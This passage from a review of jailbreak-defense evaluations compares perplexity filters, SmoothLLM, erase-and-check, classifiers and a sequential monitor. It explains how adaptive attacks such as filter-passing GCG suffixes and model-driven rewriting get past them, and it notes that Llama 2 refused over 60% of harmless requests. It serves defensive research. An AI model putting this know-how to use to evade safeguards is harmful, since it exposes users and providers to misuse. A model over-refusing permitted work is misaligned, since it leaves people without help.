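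The only large improvement came from self-denoised smoothing, which cut the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%. Pratap and colleagues dismiss the defense as adding noise because success on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%. But that rise is not significant even before adjusting for multiple comparisons. The drop on Granite is twice as large as SmoothLLM's effect on Phi-4 and would remain significant after adjusting for 30 comparisons. Hiding 30% of a prompt may remove enough of a story to weaken the attack on some models. The success rates leave out 43 errors among the run's 600 conversations.

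All of these results share a few limits. The automatic judge was Llama Guard 3, and an earlier version of Llama Guard missed most harmful answers in the comparison by Chao and colleagues. Three people checked a subset of the labels, but the paper reports no agreement rate. It also reports no tests of any defense on GCG suffixes, and the jailbreaks were a static set.

The sequential monitor carries a different kind of guarantee. After each of four turns in a conversation, the audit's version scores the evidence of harm and updates a running total:

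Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ),

where xᵢ is positive if the i-th turn looks more like an attack than like harmless conversation, and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold. A theorem from 1971 shows that this rule has, asymptotically, the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, provided that x is negative on average before an attack begins and positive afterwards.

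The attacks in this test split a harmful goal into turns that each looked innocent. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those, or 12%. It also raised one in 15% of the other 3,474. Those conversations appear to have been failed attacks, for which an alarm would be appropriate, although Pratap and colleagues call the alarms false. The low detection rate is the stronger finding. Innocent-looking turns never push the total up, so the theorem's condition fails.

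The audit used its own choice of running total, so it did not quite test the published monitor, whose designers reported stopping 93% of such attacks. The paper also doesn't report how often the same conversations succeeded without a monitor. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single-prompt jailbreaks when undefended, but 75.7% of the split-up attacks on it succeeded with the monitor running.

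## Independent comparisons on fixed sets of attacks

Each team that invented a defense chose its own requests, models and judge to test it, so the teams' results are hard to compare. A benchmark keeps these the same for every defense, so differences in the scores come from the defenses and their settings.

For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues ran four attacks on undefended models, saved the prompts, and replayed them against the same models with each defense in place. They say this may be the simplest type of evaluation. As with any static set of prompts, a low attack success rate shows only that a defense stops those prompts.

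This comparison is only partly independent. The JailbreakBench team includes all four SmoothLLM authors, the creators of PAIR, and the creators of RandomSearch, which joins a handwritten template to an optimized string. The results show little sign of favoritism, though, since SmoothLLM did worse against PAIR here than in its original paper.

### Four attacks and five defenses

The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B in percent. There were 100 requests, so one point is one request.

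| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Synonym substitution | Non-dictionary words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| PAIR | 69 | 69 | 55 | 0 | 22 | 61 |
| Role-play template | 90 | 90 | 73 | 1 | 17 | 89 |
| RandomSearch | 89 | 88 | 68 | 24 | 2 | 91 |

The role-play template is the popular Jailbreak Chat prompt from March 2023. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and swapped 10% of the characters in each copy, and erase-and-check deleted up to 20 tokens. Synonym substitution replaced each word with a synonym 5% of the time.

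The perplexity filter stopped nearly all GCG prompts but none of the successful PAIR or template prompts. SmoothLLM did about as well against GCG and stopped roughly a fifth of the PAIR and template prompts. RandomSearch prompts contain an optimized string, but the perplexity filter missed almost all of them, probably because the long, fluent template keeps the prompt's average perplexity low. A windowed filter might have caught the string.

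In the SmoothLLM paper's test, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47%, a larger drop than Chao and colleagues found, although they changed twice as many characters. The judge inside the defense may explain part of the difference. To decide which answers look like jailbreaks, they used Llama Guard, which missed most harmful answers in their own comparison of judges. If the model complies with three of the ten copies, SmoothLLM with a perfect judge returns one of the seven refusals. Llama Guard would miss about two of the three harmful answers and leave them among the answers judged safe, so SmoothLLM would return a harmful answer about one time in five.

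Synonym substitution did surprisingly well, with no attack succeeding more than 24% of the time on any of the four models tested. Oddly, replacing one word in twenty disabled the role-play template far more often than garbling a tenth of its characters. Crude synonyms may sometimes change the request, so that the answer no longer fulfils the original goal and the judge marks it as safe. A 12-word request has a 46% chance of having at least one word replaced. Chao and colleagues checked only how often each defense made the models refuse harmless requests, which wouldn't detect a helpful answer to a slightly different question. The result needs a test of answer quality before anyone relies on it.

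### Models that refuse without help

Vicuna is an easy target. The results on the other three models look quite different, again in percent.

| Model | Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Synonym substitution | Non-dictionary words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GCG | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | PAIR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | Role-play template | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
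| Llama 2 | RandomSearch | 90 | 73 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 71 | 17 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | Role-play template | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | RandomSearch | 93 | 61 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 34 | 30 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | Role-play template | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | RandomSearch | 78 | 70 | 56 | 10 | 5 | 46 |

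The template that succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna failed every time on the other three models, even with no defense. The perplexity filter made no difference on any model, because it let the template through on Vicuna and the other models already refused it. For this attack, the choice of model matters far more than the choice between the filter and SmoothLLM.

Llama 2 resists attacks partly because it is overcautious. It refused more than 60% of the 100 harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Chao and colleagues also used a system prompt that instructed Llama 2 to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's system prompt only instructed it to give helpful, detailed and polite answers.

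PAIR can jailbreak Llama 2, despite the 0% result. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PAIR got a harmful answer to 44 of 60 questions on the same model. It used 4,300 prompts, of which 119 worked. That is a success rate of 73% per question but less than 3% per prompt, so the number of attempts accounts for much of the gap between the two papers.

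The GPT results are harder to interpret because OpenAI may have patched the models before the replay. PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 71% to 17% with the perplexity filter, which is strange because the filter stopped none of PAIR's successful prompts on Vicuna. Removing non-dictionary words, which also did little on Vicuna, gave 18%, and synonym substitution gave 21%. The most likely explanation is that PAIR's prompts had mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 by then, even without a defense. If the true undefended rate was about 20%, SmoothLLM's 5% is a much smaller reduction than the 71% baseline suggests. Chao and colleagues saw a similar drop with GCG, whose success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5% after they released the prompts, probably because of safety patches.

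Patching may also explain why two studies got conflicting results with the role-play template. Xu and colleagues found that it succeeded in 261 of 300 attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106. Chao and colleagues used a model with the same version name and had no successes in 100 attempts. They suspect that OpenAI had patched the model against the template because it was so popular.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) found the same pattern on somewhat newer models. Luo and Han tested the role-play template and two other well-known persona prompts, with five attempts per request. The template succeeded for every request on Vicuna and for none on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Plain harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, so adding the template made both models more likely to refuse. Luo and Han attribute this to safety training against fixed personas.

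Other readable attacks still worked. TAP, a relative of PAIR that discards weak drafts before sending them, succeeded for 36% of requests on GPT-4o and 17% on Claude Sonnet 4 within 80 attempts, compared with 11% and 9% for the plain requests. ReNeLLM, which also uses a language model to write its prompts, reached 87% on GPT-4o but only 12% on Claude. A well-known handwritten prompt therefore doesn't represent fluent jailbreaks in general, and testing a recent model with only such prompts will make it look safer than it is.

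### Deletion or classification

Erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on shortened versions of a prompt, looks like the best defense against readable prompts in JailbreakBench, though deleting parts of the prompt probably contributes little to that result.

Against erase-and-check on Vicuna, GCG succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 0% for PAIR and 1% for a long role-play template. If deleting tokens were what stopped the attacks, the defense should have done best against GCG, because deleting 20 tokens can remove a GCG suffix but barely changes a long template.

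The safety filter in this version was Llama Guard. Chao and colleagues print instructions for it to judge whether the model's answer is unsafe, which suggests that it checked the answers to the shortened prompts instead of the prompts themselves. That would explain the odd order. A role-play prompt still works after losing a few tokens, so Llama Guard gets up to 21 harmful answers and has to flag only one. A GCG prompt usually stops working once part of its suffix is gone, which leaves fewer harmful answers to flag.

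A second comparison used a filter that reads only the prompt, and the order was similar. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 attacks on nine models, with 160 questions in 16 categories and eight defenses. Their version of erase-and-check used Llama 2 as the filter. These are the shares of attack prompts that got past three of the defenses:

| Attack | Erase-and-check | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard |
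|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template | 4% | 49% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 1% | 47% | 0% |
| PAIR | 49% | 61% | 85% |
| TAP | 48% | 67% | 90% |
| GCG | 70% | 52% | 20% |

Prompt Guard is a small classifier that Meta trained on a large collection of attacks. It stopped essentially all of the template and AutoDAN prompts without deleting anything, so deletion isn't necessary for that result. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks, and its prompts probably resemble ones in the training data.

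If GCG's suffixes were within the length limit, the 70% for GCG and the theorem by Kumar and colleagues together imply that the Llama 2 filter inside erase-and-check flagged no more than about 30% of the bare questions. In the original paper, it flagged 92% of AdvBench requests. Many of the questions in *JailbreakRadar* are milder than those in AdvBench, and a certificate is of little use when the filter doesn't classify the request as harmful.

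Deletion may still be useful despite these results. Kumar and colleagues showed that it helps when an attacker has optimized a suffix to fool the filter, but neither comparison included such attacks. Running the same filter on the same prompts with and without deletion would show how much it helps against the attacks tested here.

### Why one perplexity filter blocked handwritten jailbreaks

Xu and colleagues compared nine attacks and seven defenses. They collected prompts that had already worked on an undefended model and counted how many got past each defense. The results for the perplexity filter are the most surprising. The table shows their results on Vicuna alongside the two other comparisons.

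| Defense and attack | Chao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, GCG | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Perplexity filter, PAIR | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter, handwritten templates | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter, AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | not tested | 3% | 100% |
| SmoothLLM, GCG | 5% | 15% | not tested |
| SmoothLLM, PAIR | 80% | 71% | not tested |
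| SmoothLLM, handwritten templates | 81% | 68% | not tested |
| SmoothLLM, AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | not tested | 97% | not tested |

The columns use slightly different measures. The first shows each defended success rate divided by the undefended one, and the last counts all attack prompts across several models, including those that would have failed without a defense. In the third row, the first and last columns use a single role-play template, while Xu and colleagues used 77.

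PAIR's prompts passed a perplexity filter in all three comparisons. In the two that tested SmoothLLM, it stopped most GCG prompts but let most fluent ones through. Results differed sharply for handwritten templates and AutoDAN prompts, most of which the filter in the middle column blocked.

That filter was unusually strict. It also blocked 24% of 805 harmless prompts on Vicuna and 31% on Llama 2, while the plain filter that Jain and colleagues tested on Vicuna blocked 11%. But strictness alone doesn't explain why it stopped AutoDAN's prompts and let PAIR's through, since both kinds are readable.

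Length may be the explanation if the filter used windows, because a longer prompt contains more windows that could exceed the threshold. If 1% of ordinary 10-token windows exceeded it, the filter would block 3% of 30-token prompts but 45% of 600-token ones. PAIR's prompts tend to be short, while AutoDAN's and most handwritten templates are long. The sample that Xu and colleagues print for these attacks also contains an emoji and a bracketed label, either of which could raise a window's perplexity. This explanation is a guess, since their description of the filter mentions only an average over tokens, which fits the plain version better.

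If this explanation is right, the filter flagged long prompts with irregular formatting rather than recognizing jailbreaks, and it would also flag a harmless contract or a page of code. The result still shows that perplexity filters can stop some readable attacks. A provider willing to accept the same false alarms could get the same protection, but PAIR would still get through.

The threshold also explains the 20% for GCG in the last column. Chu and colleagues set theirs slightly above the highest GPT-2 perplexity of any question in their set, which evidently let some suffixes through. This lenient filter blocked none of the template or AutoDAN prompts, but it blocked 86% of harmful questions translated into Zulu and would presumably block harmless questions in Zulu about as often. These comparisons include no more direct measurement of how a perplexity filter affects speakers of less common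 languages.

The perplexity filter did worse in a larger test by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025). In *DecipherGuard*, they applied ten attacks to 1,879 harmful requests, which gave 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Five of the attacks use fixed wording, three encode or translate the request, and two disguise it as a programming task. The filter blocked 28.67% of the prompts. They set its threshold at 106, using a method meant to keep false alarms at an acceptable level, such as 1%.

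Yang and colleagues also give an overall score that combines the share of attacks blocked (DSR) with the false alarm rate (FAR):

score = √(DSR × (1 − FAR)).

The perplexity filter scored 45.83%, which implies a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.4583² / 0.2867, or about 27%. It flagged 29% of jailbreaks and 27% of harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished between them. The 2,000 harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of short instructions. Short text often has high perplexity, so a threshold that produced few false alarms on another set of prompts could easily produce many on this one.

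The attack set did not include GCG or other optimized suffixes, the one kind of text that the filter detects well. DecipherGuard, a version of Llama Guard that also decodes and translates prompts, blocked 94%. Yang and colleagues had trained it on examples of the same ten attacks, so that figure is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Combined defenses

No defense in these comparisons was best against every attack, so combining several is an obvious idea. Chu and colleagues combined all eight defenses they tested: the perplexity filter, erase-and-check, Prompt Guard, three versions of Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service, and Self-Reminder, which surrounds the user's prompt with a reminder to answer responsibly. The table gives average success rates across the models.

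| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Self-Reminder | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template | 62% | 62% | 54% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 70% | 70% | 61% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| RandomSearch | 87% | 87% | 79% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 51% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 57% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
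| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 55% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

Some defenses can stop some fluent jailbreaks. The combination completely stopped the role-play template and AutoDAN, both of which are readable. Classifiers trained to recognize attacks or harmful content were responsible for this result. The perplexity filter had no effect on either attack, and Self-Reminder, the only input transformation among the eight, lowered their success rates by less than ten percentage points.

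Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the prompts. Attacks that start from a few known templates produce similar prompts that differ from ordinary questions, so a classifier can learn to spot them. PAIR and TAP generate new text for each request. DrAttack, which splits a request into less recognizable fragments, did best against the combination.

Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the attacks, however. On average, the undefended models answered 42% of the bare questions, and about three quarters of those answers came from just six categories, including political campaigning, adult content and impersonation. Models and classifiers often don't treat such questions as harmful. A PAIR prompt that politely asks one of these questions may pass all eight defenses because the bare question would have passed too. Measuring PAIR's contribution would require the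 success rate of the bare questions against the combined defenses, which Chu and colleagues don't report.

They also measured only attacks, which leaves out the main drawback of combining defenses, that more harmless prompts get blocked. Seven of the eight defenses can block a prompt or an answer, and it takes only one of them to do so. If each of the seven wrongly blocked 3% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, together they would block about 19%.

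In tests by Xu and colleagues, a tool called Aegis stopped more than 99% of attacks on Vicuna, but also more than 99% of harmless prompts. Bergeron, which uses a second language model to check the first, had the best balance. It let through 98% of harmless prompts on Vicuna and an average of 29% of the successful attacks, compared with 65% for SmoothLLM. Like the classifiers in *JailbreakRadar*, it responds to what a prompt means, but it requires running another model.

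Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defenses that check the prompt, change it, or check the answer. They first measured how individual defenses, and combinations of the same type, affected the quality of ordinary answers, and kept those that reduced it least. They then tested these against attacks and combined the best ones across the three types. They conclude that no single defense is best everywhere, but that well-chosen combinations give substantial protection with little loss of quality. They also cite two other comparisons that found no universally best defense, PandaGuard (19 attacks and nine defenses) and the Security-Efficiency-Utility framework (nine attacks and nine guardrails).

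Luo and Han left the persona prompts out of the defense tests because they no longer worked on advanced models. This makes the tests harder and more relevant, since blocking an obsolete attack can't improve a defense's results. They also limited every attack to a fixed number of queries and counted a request as broken if any attempt within that limit succeeded. This avoids unfairly comparing an attack that gets one try with another that gets hundreds.

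Allowing many tries creates a different problem on a weak model, which may give a harmful answer if an attacker repeats the plain request. The table shows how often Luo and Han got a harmful answer this way.

| Attempts allowed | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% | 9% |

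With 80 attempts, plain requests did better on Vicuna than TAP, which reached 75%. Some of these successes may be errors by the judge, a HarmBench model that wrongly marked 26.8% of harmless answers as harmful in the JailbreakBench comparison. Over many attempts, even a much lower error rate would produce false successes.

The main defense tests used Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because attacks often succeed on them without a defense, which leaves more room to see an improvement. But a large drop in attack success on those models may mostly reflect the combination blocking plain harmful requests, which a better-trained model would refuse by itself. Luo and Han report that the defenses also work well on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Results on models like these are a better guide for a provider deciding what protection to add today.

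## Tests in which the attack is aimed at the defense

A fixed set of prompts doesn't account for a real attacker, who would study the defense and change the attack. Image recognition researchers learned how much this matters several years before anyone published a defense against jailbreaks.

### The precedent in image recognition

In image classification, an adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for telling such images from natural ones and evaded all ten by adapting the attack's objective to each detector. They concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Earlier attacks had produced those properties only because nothing in their objectives discouraged them. GCG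 suffixes have high perplexity for the same reason, since GCG's objective does not penalize it.

Other defenses were designed to clean an image before it was classified. Jain and colleagues recount that this often stalls the attacker's optimizer, because the cleaning step can hide the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. This makes the defense look strong, but attackers who knew about it usually got around it by changing the optimization procedure. Jain and colleagues mention one cleaning defense from 2022 that nobody had broken when they wrote, though later analyses gave hints that attacking it merely took too much computation.

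Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set out what a proper test requires in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker must design the attack after the defense is fully specified, use everything known about it, and obey only the limits that the test sets for all attackers. If the defenders then change the defense, they must test the new version with a new attack designed for it.

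In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, even though the researchers who proposed them had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. A team's failure to break its own defense is therefore weak evidence that the defense works, unless its attacks were strong.

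### Why text might be different

Jain and colleagues argued that text might be harder to attack than images. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can use the gradient to adjust every pixel at once, and a single gradient calculation can be enough. A token can only be replaced by another token, so GCG uses the gradient as a rough guide and then tests many candidates. Jain and colleagues allowed GCG 513,000 model evaluations and estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

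A second goal, such as low perplexity, makes the search harder because a 20-token suffix leaves little room to satisfy both goals. A longer suffix doesn't necessarily help, because it adds possible strings but the search, with the same budget, still tries only a small number of them.

This argument applies to the optimizers available in 2023 and to attackers who search token by token. A person writing a role-play prompt produces low-perplexity text without searching for it.

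### The defenders' own attacks

To attack the perplexity filter, Jain and colleagues gave GCG a combined objective to minimize:

L = (1 − w) × L_target + w × L_ppl

L_target is low when the model is likely to comply, L_ppl is low when the suffix has low perplexity, and w sets the balance between them. At w = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Any higher weight made the attack ineffective.

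They also tried shorter suffixes at the same weight. The last column uses the filter with 10-token windows.

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passing the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

Adding the perplexity term made GCG's suffixes much less effective. Without it, GCG had succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. But the 10-token suffix was both more effective and harder to detect than the 20-token one. If passing the filter and jailbreaking the model were independent, about 17% of the 10-token attacks would do both, compared with 5% of the 20-token attacks. Shortening the suffix would then have tripled the attack's success rate, which suggests that stronger versions remained to be found.

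The paraphraser did worse in its white-box test. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat as the paraphraser and found an input that it reworded into exactly the ten-token adversarial string they had chosen. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. They expected the attack to be much harder if the paraphraser's parameters were secret. But secrecy offers less protection against fluent prompts, since PAIR doesn't need the parameters and still got past the paraphraser in the adaptive test by Wang and colleagues.

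One test of retokenization used a suffix made of single characters, which leaves the defense little to split. With the defense on, this suffix succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, no better than a bare request, while ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded 52% of the time. On Guanaco, the single-character suffix succeeded 50% of the time and the GCG suffixes 52%. The form of the new suffix was chosen with retokenization in mind, but the suffix was optimized without the defense in place, so the search got no feedback from it.

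Robey and colleagues prove that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because the random changes and the vote leave no gradient to follow. Experience with images suggests caution, since a missing gradient often meant only that the attacker needed a different method. Robey and colleagues then built a stand-in for SmoothLLM that changes random tokens instead of random characters, because changing characters gives each copy of the prompt a different number of tokens, so the gradients can't be combined. They optimized suffixes against the stand-in and used them on SmoothLLM with ten copies.

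The new suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. It may be difficult to make a suffix that survives random changes, or the stand-in may have been a poor guide, because replacing a whole token is quite different from misspelling it. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the suffixes could at least survive changes to their tokens.

These tests varied the objective, the length, the spacing and the system under attack, but all of them used optimized strings rather than readable prose. They show whether GCG could be adapted to a defense, but an attacker who knows about the defense can also abandon GCG. Robey and colleagues recognized this gap and listed attacks with meaningful content among their directions for future research.

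### Suffixes that pass a word-pair filter

Later work showed that optimized suffixes could do much better against perplexity filters than the 2023 tests suggested. For *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues built a filter from counts of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. It estimates the probability that token b follows token a as

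P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a),

where C(a, b) is how often the pair occurs and C(a) is how often a occurs. They add 1 to the count of every pair so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter then computes perplexity over each window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs:

PPL = (Π 1 / P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁))^(1/7), with i running from 2 to 8.

A prompt passes the filter if its perplexity is below 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of real text through. The threshold is so high because the filter predicts each token from only the one before it. But the filter needs no GPU, works the same way for every model, and contains no neural network for an attacker to exploit.

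The 99.9% figure doesn't hold for every language. The team translated 300 harmful requests and counted how many the filter rejected:

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Korean | 0% |
| French | 37.7% | Chinese | 0% |
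| German | 29.0% | | |

These are plain requests without any attack text, so a harmless question in Finnish would probably be rejected just as often. Boreiko and colleagues attribute the differences to how complex each language's word forms are, but the alphabet fits the numbers better. Apart from English, every language here that uses the Latin alphabet has a rejection rate above 17%, while every language in another script is at 1% or less. The tokenizer may split other scripts into very short pieces that follow one another predictably.

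They then tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and a system prompt that stresses safety. BEAST, the only attack not discussed so far, builds a suffix from likely next tokens. They first ran each attack in its original form without the filter. They then added the filter and ran a version of each attack that keeps only text the filter would pass.

| Attack | Ten-model average, original | Ten-model average, adapted | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, adapted |
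|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| RandomSearch | 89% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 22% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 4% | 2% |

The filter reduces the success rates of GCG and RandomSearch to about zero when the attacks are not adapted to it, so it would have looked almost perfect against them in a static test. Adapted versions succeed 24% and 82% of the time, respectively. On average, the filter lowers the success rates of the adapted attacks by less than ten percentage points.

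Adapted GCG also beats PAIR on nine of the ten models, even though PAIR produces readable text. The exception is Llama 3.2 1B, where neither exceeds 5%. An attacker facing a perplexity filter may do better by adapting a suffix to it than by switching to readable prompts. This is the main evidence that fluent jailbreaks are not the only serious threat to these filters.

PAIR was unusually weak in this study, though. Without a filter, it succeeded only 19% of the time on Vicuna-13B, compared with 69% in JailbreakBench, which used a milder system prompt and different requests. Its rates of 2% to 5% on most of the Llama models are hard to distinguish from zero, because the automatic judge marked 4% of harmless answers as harmful in a check against 2,000 hand-labeled responses. RandomSearch's 82% doesn't measure the effect of suffixes alone, because the attack also uses a readable template.

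The team measured the attacker's computation by counting the arithmetic operations needed to produce an attack, a number that doesn't depend on the hardware. This table gives the median for RandomSearch on Llama 2 7B over 50 requests. The last filter is the windowed one from Jain and colleagues.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Operations per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ |
| Word pairs | 62% | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ |
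| Windowed, scored by Llama 2 | 62% | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ |

Both filters lower the success rate by the same amount, but the windowed filter makes the attack take almost seven times as much computation, while the word-pair filter makes it take one and a half times as much. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra computation gives a false sense of security. Jain and colleagues, who want defenses to increase the computation an attacker needs, would count it as a benefit. But on a graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the windowed filter would lengthen the attack only from about 6 minutes to 39. The extra time would hardly discourage someone who needs a single attack, though it might discourage someone who needs thousands.

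The filters in this table are more lenient than those in the 2023 tests. Boreiko and colleagues set both filters to pass 99.9% of ordinary instructions, while Jain and colleagues' windowed filter passed about 91%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the word-pair filter to pass only 95% of real text, RandomSearch's success rate on Llama 2 7B reached at most about 25%. A filter this strict can therefore still stop most adapted suffixes, but it rejects one harmless text in twenty.

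The way they adapted the attacks probably explains some of the improvement too. Jain and colleagues had GCG optimize a single score that combined perplexity and attack success. Boreiko and colleagues required only that each candidate pass the filter, so the search did not have to make the text more fluent than the filter required.

The filter made the suffixes more like ordinary text. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted RandomSearch strings mostly use common word pairs, and the adapted GCG strings draw heavily on pairs typical of Reddit. But a string of common pairs can still make no sense, as in "at the end of a lot of the same time", where each word commonly follows the one before it. This filter can't recognize such a suffix, but a detector that evaluates whole sentences might.

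### Twelve later defenses

The broadest set of adaptive tests so far is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They attacked twelve defenses, many with previously reported attack success rates near zero.

The list doesn't include perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, paraphrasing, retokenization, semantic smoothing or erase-and-check. The only overlap with the defenses discussed so far is PromptGuard, a version of the Meta classifier tested in *JailbreakRadar*. These are the results of the automated attacks:

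| Approach | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
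| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check on the model's behavior | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, so it isn't strictly a success rate. The benchmarks also differ between defenses, and Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by these numbers. It is fairer to compare each defense's static result with its adaptive one. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, for example, succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark and 96% of the time when they were adapted to the defense.

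Of the twelve defenses, only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and both failed almost completely. Most of the others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email. The evidence about jailbreaks is therefore much narrower than the total of twelve suggests.

Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable two years after Jain and colleagues had called them weak, but they got most of their results with other methods. In one, a language model proposes attack texts and is trained on their scores. In another, a language model repeatedly revises the most promising texts in a pool. Neither method needs gradients from the model under attack, so the difficulty of searching token by token offers little protection.

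The successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues print are mostly in readable English, so a perplexity filter would be unlikely to block them, although the researchers did not test one. The effect of SmoothLLM and paraphrasing is harder to predict. Both stop some readable prompts, but the same attack methods could use feedback from the defended system to find prompts that still work.

The attacker in these tests has plenty of computing power, and the tests don't measure how much harder each defense makes an attack. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers, but they found that their own attacks still worked when several detectors were combined.

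### Two kinds of attack on the same safeguards

Even an adaptive test can be misleading if it uses only one kind of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards separately and together on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The safeguards included a windowed perplexity filter and a version of SmoothLLM that makes four copies of the prompt and swaps 10% of the characters.

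They used two adaptive attacks. The first is a genetic search similar to the AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues, which recombines fluent sentences that frame the request. In the second, a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. They also replayed one fixed gibberish suffix with every request. These are some of the success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Safeguard | Fixed suffix | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
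|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| SmoothLLM-style vote | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The perplexity filter blocked all 100 prompts with the suffix and none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same threshold for both, a comparison missing from the audit by Pratap and colleagues. All 100 suffix prompts ended in the same string, so that result covers only one suffix.

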